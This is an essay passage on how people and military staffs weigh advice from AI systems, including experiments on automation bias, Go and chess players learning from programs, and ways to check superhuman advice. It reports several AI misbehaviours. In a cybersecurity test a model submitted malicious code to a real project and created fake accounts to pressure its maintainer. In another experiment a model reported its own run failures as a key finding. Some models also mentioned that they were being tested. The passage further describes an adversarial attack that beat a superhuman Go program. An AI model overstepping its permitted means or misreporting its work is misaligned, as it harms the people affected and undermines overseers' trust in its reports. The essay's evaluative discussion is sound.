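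Small cash rewards and penalties helped only a little. When the experimenters mentioned the money before every question, people with access to AI declined to answer 8 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for people without it. Participants did not know that the AI would get these questions wrong, and someone whose chatbot is usually right has some reason to trust it, so they were not necessarily being foolish. Still, the experiments suggest that a ready answer makes it harder to admit ignorance, which could discourage a commander from waiting for better evidence.

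Few experiments concern national security. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of advice. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little more showed automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the result is more relevant to how much training officers need than to how officers would behave in a war.

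People can also like an adviser without acting on the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide how much of a £97 lottery prize to give to charity after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers. People rated the chatbot much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but average donations were £26 after talking to the chatbot, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, differences small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot and the human advisers suggested similar amounts, so there was little reason for their effects to differ. Still, the favourable ratings were a poor guide to influence. The same was true of the Pentagon's monthly analysis of Vietnam, which nearly every reader surveyed called useful.

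### Telling correct advice from incorrect

Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate two things: how willing people are to follow advice, and how well they can tell correct advice from incorrect. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of correct advice that people follow when it contradicts them. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of incorrect advice that they follow when it contradicts them. If a person is right with probability p and an AI with probability q, then

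accuracy with advice = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

The formula assumes that their errors are independent and that nobody abandons an answer the AI agrees with.

In a hypothetical example, a person answers 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI answers 90 per cent correctly. When the two disagree, the person follows the AI's advice half of the time if it is correct and 30 per cent of the time if it is incorrect.

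| Before the advice | Cases in 100 | Right after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 54 | 54 |
| Only the AI right | 36 | 18 |
| Only the person right | 6 | 4.2 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 76.2 |

The advice has helped a great deal, but the person would have done better to accept every recommendation, which would have made them right 90 per cent of the time. By using their own judgement, they correct 4.2 decisions the AI got wrong but get 18 wrong that it got right.

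To beat the AI, the person must rescue more decisions than they spoil. If they still follow 30 per cent of the incorrect advice, they can afford to reject at most 4.2 of the 36 correct recommendations, so they must follow more than 88.3 per cent of them. The model measures the ability this takes as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell correct advice from incorrect at all. The person in the example has a d′ of 0.52 and would need more than 1.72. A person who overrules the AI less often needs less ability to match it, as long as they pick the right cases.

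| Incorrect advice followed | Correct advice they must follow to match the AI | d′ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88.3% | 1.72 |
| 60% | 93.3% | 1.25 |
| 90% | 98.3% | 0.85 |

But the possible gain is small. Someone with a d′ of 1, nearly twice that of the person in the example, could reach only 90.2 per cent, and only by overruling the AI in about 1 per cent of all decisions.

The same caution works well with a weaker adviser. If the AI is right only 60 per cent of the time, a person with the original hit and false-alarm rates will be right 65 per cent of the time, more often than either the person or the AI would be alone. How sceptical a person should be therefore depends on how good the adviser is, which the person may not know at first.

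Real people did slightly worse than the person in the example. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people from ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. When the AI contradicted them, people usually kept their own answer. On average, they followed the AI 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong, which implies a d′ of about 0.43.

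### Keeping the judgements independent

Berger and colleagues propose that people should not see the AI's advice before deciding. One person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

In all ten datasets, this method was more accurate than giving people advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The second person sided with a correct AI 71 per cent of the time, about twice as often as people accepted correct advice that contradicted them. They also sided with an incorrect AI about half the time, but the AI was usually right, so the method gained more accuracy than it lost. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

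The researchers calculated these results by pairing people who had already answered without AI. No hospital or other organisation used the procedure, and a real tie-breaker might guess that the AI had disagreed with someone and behave differently. The method is also limited by the tie-breaker's ability. With people who are right 60 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, it would produce

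0.54 + (0.06 × 0.6) + (0.36 × 0.6) = 0.79

That is better than 76 per cent but still well below the AI alone, and the problem would be worse with AI systems that outperform all human experts. Independence is most useful when the people are good enough to catch the AI's mistakes. A headquarters could still use independence to get an honest second opinion, much as Moltke did by asking his most junior officer first.

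### Advisers that sometimes stay silent

An adviser can also choose when to speak. Wolczynski and colleagues gave 455 online participants eight personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on all eight. The other group was told that its AI would advise only when its input was useful, and the AI stayed silent on two decisions. Both groups then received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to the AI's choice.

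| | AI always advised | AI sometimes stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| People who considered themselves expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The rise among self-described experts differed significantly, in the statistical sense, from the change among everyone else, which was a small fall that could easily be chance. The effect depended on whether people believed they were experts, not on how accurately they answered the questions. Silence seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it increased acceptance, since experts who received constant advice accepted less of it as the session went on.

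The researchers attribute this increase to lower mental effort, because experts tire of comparing every recommendation with their own view. But they estimate that lower effort accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the increase. Another possible reason is that the AI that always gave advice sometimes told people to swap one good option for another, which may have seemed pointless. The researchers found no sign that such disagreements put experts off, but with only 115 experts, the study could have missed a modest effect.

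The experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and the AI's advice was always sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm. The AI withheld advice at random, whereas a real system would be designed to stay silent when it was likely to be wrong. The result gives an adviser to confident officers a reason to leave out minor suggestions, but it is weak evidence for withholding an important warning.

### Advice with unpersuasive reasons

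Dowding's graph is famous because it supposedly made a correct conclusion obvious. But an adviser may be right and still give reasons that the recipient finds unconvincing. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem with 121 people and eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's party or prepare for work. They measured each person's values with a questionnaire, then offered three AI advisers.

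| Adviser | Chosen for advice |
|---|---|
| Recommended the option the person's values favoured, for reasons the person shared | 31% |
| Recommended that option, for reasons based on a competing value | 29% |
| Recommended the other option, for reasons the person shared | 40% |

People were most willing to consult an adviser who shared their values but disagreed about what to do. This preference disappeared when they chose advisers for new tasks. They were also warier when the AI had more control. They rejected all three advisers in 12 per cent of choices about which to consult, and in 38 per cent of choices about which would act on their behalf.

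The dilemmas in this study had no correct answers, so "right" meant consistent with a person's values. The researchers measured which adviser people chose, not whether they followed the advice. The study therefore suggests that people care about an adviser's reasons, but it does not show how often they reject correct advice because it is poorly explained.

In four of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, some participants saw an explanation along with the AI's answer, but explanations did not consistently make people better at telling correct advice from incorrect. Dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer were no more accurate when the advice came with explanations than when it didn't. A persuasive explanation can make people accept bad advice as well as good, so the adviser's record on similar cases may be a better guide.

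### From participants to commanders

Experiments measure whether advice changes someone's mind, but acting on military advice took more than a commander's agreement. A participant who accepts advice can change an answer with a click. Coastal Command's officers accepted the shallow depth setting but still had to wait for a new pistol, and McNamara accepted JASON's finding about the bombing of North Vietnam but could not stop the bombing. In experiments, the advice also always reaches the participant, whereas Dickins may never have put the turret proposal to Harris.

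The stakes are also far lower. In one of the film experiments, a wrong answer cost ten cents. It is unclear how larger stakes would affect a commander. They might encourage more careful checking, or make it harder to abandon a familiar method and take the blame if the new one failed.

The largest difference between these experiments and war is that an enemy adapts. U-boats changed how they crossed the Bay of Biscay when aircraft began finding them at night, whereas a skin lesion looks the same whichever AI a hospital uses. Suppose an enemy adapts until the AI in the worked example is right only half the time. A person who has learned to accept all its advice will then be right 50 per cent of the time, while the sceptic who scored 76 per cent will be right 61 per cent of the time. Scepticism that looks like a mistake in an experiment with fixed questions could therefore be useful in a war.

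Researchers could test whether the source of advice affects its adoption by running wargames in which serving officers face a live opponent and receive sound but counterintuitive advice from a randomly chosen source. The main difficulty is finding enough officers. If 40 per cent would adopt the advice from one source and 60 per cent from another, the researchers would need nearly 100 officers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

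## Acting on advice from AI systems that outperform their users

*Superhuman advice* is advice from a system that outperforms the best human experts on the question asked. Unlike the researchers in most experiments on advice, a commander who receives it usually does not know the right answer. Nobody on the staff can work out a better answer to check it against, so the commander has to rely on other checks.

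### By proof, by trial, or by acting once

A mathematician can safely accept a proof from a system that is far better at mathematics than any person if the system writes it in a formal language and a much simpler program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones. By late 2026 AI models had solved several well-known open problems, and computers had checked some of the proofs in this way. The mathematician must still check that the formal statement matches the original question, but doesn't have to trust the AI or follow its reasoning.

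Planners can check parts of a military plan in a similar way. If a system produces a schedule for 300 transport flights that no human planner could have found, a clerk with a spreadsheet can confirm that it never needs one aircraft in two places at once. But the schedule also depends on the enemy leaving the airfields intact, which nobody can prove in advance.

People can answer more questions with repeated trials that take few resources. Coastal Command could test a new spacing of depth charges over many attacks, and a Go player can try a machine's move in next week's games.

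Some advice has no such check because the user can act on it only once. A government cannot repeat an invasion to see how often the plan works. Many questions fall between these extremes. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a system can generate huge numbers of candidate solutions because checking each one takes almost no effort, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Military advice is usually closer to biomedicine, and an enemy may also change the answer while the test is running.

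### What Go and chess players learned from machines

The best evidence that experts can learn from superhuman advice comes from board games. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

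The gap soon became much larger. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while a later version, AlphaGo Zero, reached 5,185. Under the Elo system,

expected score of the weaker player = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

With a rating gap of 1,285 points, the weaker player would be expected to win about one game in 1,600. The figure is rough because the program earned its rating against other programs, but no person could expect to beat it in a match.

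Human players improved once they could study with such programs. *Computers and chess masters* summarises research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of moves in Go had been fairly stable until a free program based on the new methods appeared in early 2017. The improvement exceeded half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

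Other causes could have produced the same rise, but a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues helps test whether the program was responsible. Go players with access to the program improved significantly, while those serving in the Korean Army, who had no access, did not. Army service may also have left less time for practice, but that would not explain why the other players began to improve when they did.

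Players also adopted some of the machines' style. When researchers had a program like AlphaGo Zero replay 300 years of human games, its choices matched the human moves more often in later games, with a steep rise after 2017. *Hybrid social learning* suggests that people were copying the machine's solutions and passing them on. The change was less complete than the players' astonishment suggested. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* notes that the shifts in opening moves seem less alien when compared with the long history of the game.

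Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach a machine's ideas directly to people. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. The researchers looked for simple patterns in its internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They kept patterns that helped another AI to learn and were missing from human games, then found chess positions that illustrated each one.

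In one position, most players would attack the weakened enemy king with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulled its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieved the pressure and gave the opponent time to respond, yet it was the only plan that kept the advantage.

Four grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried such positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new ones. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint, reports that all four did better afterwards. This is weak evidence, because if each player had learned nothing and was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would still have improved one time in 16. The researchers also measured how well the players' moves matched AlphaZero's, not whether they won more games. The Korean evidence is stronger on whether people benefit, but the chess study is more informative about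 how a machine might teach them.

Even an adviser that beats every human can be badly wrong. Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, lost 3–0 to the program AlphaGo Master in 2017 and said afterward that no human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11 a few months later. A player who had copied AlphaGo Master would have copied its mistakes too, but would still have played better than before.

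Go players had advantages that commanders lack. A bad move could lose them only one game, they could use the program to analyze any position, and everyone agreed on what counted as winning. *Propagation and preservation* calls games a rare example of machines reshaping how people solve problems.

### The argument for deferring

The case for following a better adviser rests on four premises:

1. On questions of this kind, the system decides better than the user.
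2. The system pursues the user's aims.
3. Nobody the user can consult can pick out the system's mistakes well enough to improve on its decisions.
4. No opponent can exploit the user's reliance on the system.

If all four premises are true, the user should follow the advice even when it looks wrong. The first premise implies that most of the advice that looks wrong will be right, and the third implies that the user cannot identify the rest. Anyone who wants to overrule the system therefore has to doubt at least one premise.

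**Is the system better at this kind of question?** A system can be superhuman at mathematics but mediocre at judging which results matter. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Benchmark scores were a poor guide to performance on this work: GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

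*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited their output so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Bomber Command may have made the same mistake in its study of Halifax pilots, by treating an effect of the method as a fact about the pilots.

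These tasks come from a single organisation, and newer models may soon do them well, but they resemble advising a headquarters more than a chess game does. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. The models did worst in fields where theories compete and context matters, as is also true in war and policy. No model proposed a null hypothesis, the suggestion that something has no effect, without being prompted. Some of the most valuable military advice took that form, such as the findings that weaving did not protect bombers and that bombing had not measurably reduced North Vietnam's war effort in the South.

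**Does it pursue the user's aims?** In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

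The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. The incident matters for planning because the model used means nobody had approved to pursue the goal it had been given. A military planner could receive a plan that achieves the stated objective but violates a limit nobody thought to write down. People made a similar mistake in Paxson's model, which gave no weight to the lives of bomber crews.

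In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation group METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misaligned aims were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review relied entirely on that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions.

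If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited ability, that reassurance weakens as they improve, which is also when the first premise becomes most convincing. A good record does not solve this, because an adviser with slightly different aims gives the same advice as a loyal one whenever their aims agree. A hundred good answers about fuel deliveries are therefore weak evidence of how the adviser would respond to a question about a coup.

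*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided again. Five of the studies used a simulated AI.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% |
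| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |

In the last three studies, doctors working alone were at least as accurate as the AI alone, and doctors using the AI were more accurate than either. In the studies where the AI was more accurate than the doctors, the doctors would have done best to accept its answer every time.

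Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts suggest instead that doctors lost accuracy by rejecting correct advice. In the four studies where the combination failed, doctors who were right kept their answer against a mistaken AI 85 to 91 per cent of the time, but they were nearly as stubborn when they were wrong, following correct advice only 16 to 41 per cent of the time.

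So the third premise becomes more plausible as the adviser improves. The main exception is what the psychologist Paul Meehl called a "broken leg" case. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. An officer who knows that a bridge on the recommended route collapsed this morning has the same kind of reason to overrule the system. A general feeling that the route looks dangerous is a much weaker reason, since the system has probably allowed for danger already.

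A system that is better than every human opponent can still lose to one who studies it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength by inducing blunders, although amateurs could easily beat the new program. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, then learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

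An enemy that obtained a copy of a commander's AI system could search it for such weaknesses in private and ask it what it would recommend in the commander's position. Suppose supply trucks can take either of two roads and an ambusher can watch only one. An ambusher who can predict the system's advice will catch every convoy that follows it, but only about half if the commander chooses the road by tossing a coin. A good adviser could itself recommend tossing a coin, but choosing at random doesn't remove a blind spot like KataGo's.

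The four premises can therefore hold for only some of the decisions a system advises on. They are most plausible for frequent, well-measured tasks such as scheduling maintenance, and least plausible for deciding whether to start a war, where there are few comparable cases to learn from, the aims are disputed and the opponent has strong reasons to deceive.

### AI in military planning and wargames

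Armed forces are already buying AI systems that give advice. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project led by Scale AI to bring AI agents into planning and wargaming, starting with the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. In the same month, NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data and helps staff identify targets. These purchases show that armed forces want AI advice, but they don't show that it is better than an experienced staff's.

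In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues gave 214 national security experts and a set of language models a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly in individual actions and strategic tendencies. Nobody knows which choices would have ended the crisis best, so the experts' choices can't show whether the models were right. The models tested were also far weaker than those available in late 2026.

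In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. This is alarming, but Payne had no human teams play the same scenarios, and senior American officials had reached general nuclear war in the Proud Prophet wargame. The result is stronger evidence that such models should not control weapons than that they are more reckless than people.

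With AI players, a staff could run a game 1,000 times, which would remove much of the luck that makes a single wargame hard to interpret. But if the same model plays both sides, every game will repeat any bias in its assumptions about the enemy. The Sigma games had a similar problem, because American players had to decide for themselves how stubborn North Vietnam would be.

Past games offer little help in checking the models. ARI's *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), an advocacy article calling for a new national wargaming centre, describes the Pentagon's central collection of wargame data as a "desert of half-documented exercises". ARI wants money for better records, so it has a reason to make the existing ones sound bad. If the records are that poor, though, planners couldn't tell whether an AI's forecasts matched what earlier players learned.

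Official rules on military AI mostly concern weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A commander could comply with both while approving every plan an AI produced. An officer who has to approve 200 recommended targets in a ten-hour day has three minutes for each, and is then legally responsible for decisions the system has in practice made.

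### Where the comparison with wartime analysts fails

An officer could follow Blackett's argument for larger convoys by drawing two circles. AI advice may depend on patterns that nobody can express so simply. Schut and colleagues found it hard to name AlphaZero's concepts without oversimplifying them, even in a game with fixed rules. A language model can always write a clear explanation, but the explanation may not describe what produced the advice.

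Wartime analysts were also few enough that their commands could read most of what they wrote and act on much of it. AI systems can produce ideas far faster than anyone can test them, and this is already happening in science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists. Of these, 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. One of the study's lead authors told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46 per cent of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

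A headquarters that can test five ideas a month could keep up with a small team of scientists. If an AI system proposes 500 a month, the staff will have to guess which five to test. If they let the system choose, they are relying on the judgement they wanted to test. Using small teams also limited the damage from mistakes. When Coastal Command's scientists promoted a poor bombsight, only one command had it, whereas copies of one AI model could give the same bad advice to every headquarters on the same day.

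Finally, the analysts wanted their side to win the war. Dickins may have cared too much about pleasing Harris, and RAND had a client to keep, but officers could recognise these motives from other people they knew. When Blackett asked himself which convoy he would want his children to sail in, his answer was evidence that he believed his figures, but the same answer from an AI system would be very little evidence of its beliefs or motives.

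### Procedures for using the advice

A staff that cannot judge superhuman advice directly can still test it in a *staged trial* before committing everything to it. It tries the advice on a small scale, compares the results with those of similar units using the old method, and extends the advice only if it works. Bomber Command's test of de-icing paste, in which half the force used less paste, is a good model.

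Some advice loses its value if it is tried out on a small scale first. Window worked so well at first partly because German controllers were not used to it, and a few small raids would have given them time to adapt. A trial may also fail to show how an AI system will behave later. When the UK AI Security Institute repeated its test, newer Claude models attacked less, but their output more often mentioned that they were being tested, which makes their better behavior harder to interpret.

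For a decision that a government can take only once, *advance predictions* are more useful. The system has to state what the staff will observe in the next few weeks if its reasoning is correct, especially where experienced officers expect something else. Suppose it gives ten events an 80 per cent chance each, the officers give each 50 per cent, and eight of them happen. If the events are independent, the system's forecasts made that result about seven times as likely as the officers' did:

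(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) ÷ 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.9

Accurate predictions would be good evidence that the system understands the situation, but weaker evidence about the main decision, which may depend on something the predictions didn't cover. Photographs of German towns could have shown within months whether Cherwell's estimate of houses destroyed per ton of bombs was right, but not whether losing their homes would break the Germans' will to fight, as he claimed.

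An *independent second system* can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two systems each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they will be right 98.8 per cent of the time when they agree. If they share half their errors, this falls to 94.4 per cent, and if they share all of them, it stays at 90 per cent.

Models trained on similar text by similar methods probably share many errors. Evans found that models without step-by-step reasoning produced a narrow range of similar ideas, while reasoning models produced a wider range. Evans also found that AI evaluators agreed only weakly with experts. In Epoch's tests, models rated their own output above better human work, which is a problem when they are used as checkers. A second system used as a check should therefore come from a different developer and answer before it is given the first one's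 advice. Separate data may help even more. The Admiralty's estimates of U-boat numbers from radio direction-finding were a useful check on Coastal Command's sightings because the same fault was unlikely to affect both.

*Thresholds agreed beforehand* stop people from changing the standard once they know which answer they want. If following the advice gains G when it is right and loses L when it is wrong, compared with carrying on as before, it is worth following when the chance that it is right exceeds

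L ÷ (G + L)

A change of convoy route that would save four ships if it worked and lose one if it failed is worth making if its chance of working is above 20 per cent. An attack that would lose four times as much if it failed as it would gain if it succeeded needs a chance above 80 per cent. A staff could reasonably follow a system's advice on the route but not on the attack, without changing its opinion of the system.

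Anthropic's early-warning threshold for the risks of AI systems automating AI research shows how a threshold can fail. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If two well-informed groups can disagree about whether the same models have crossed a threshold, it is too vague to settle an argument. A military staff would do better to base its threshold on something countable, such as how often the system's routes had beaten the planners' in 50 matched convoys, and have someone outside the project do the counting.

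A threshold also needs a deadline. If the enemy will be able to close a strait by Friday, the staff should decide on Monday what to do if the evidence is still inconclusive on Thursday night.
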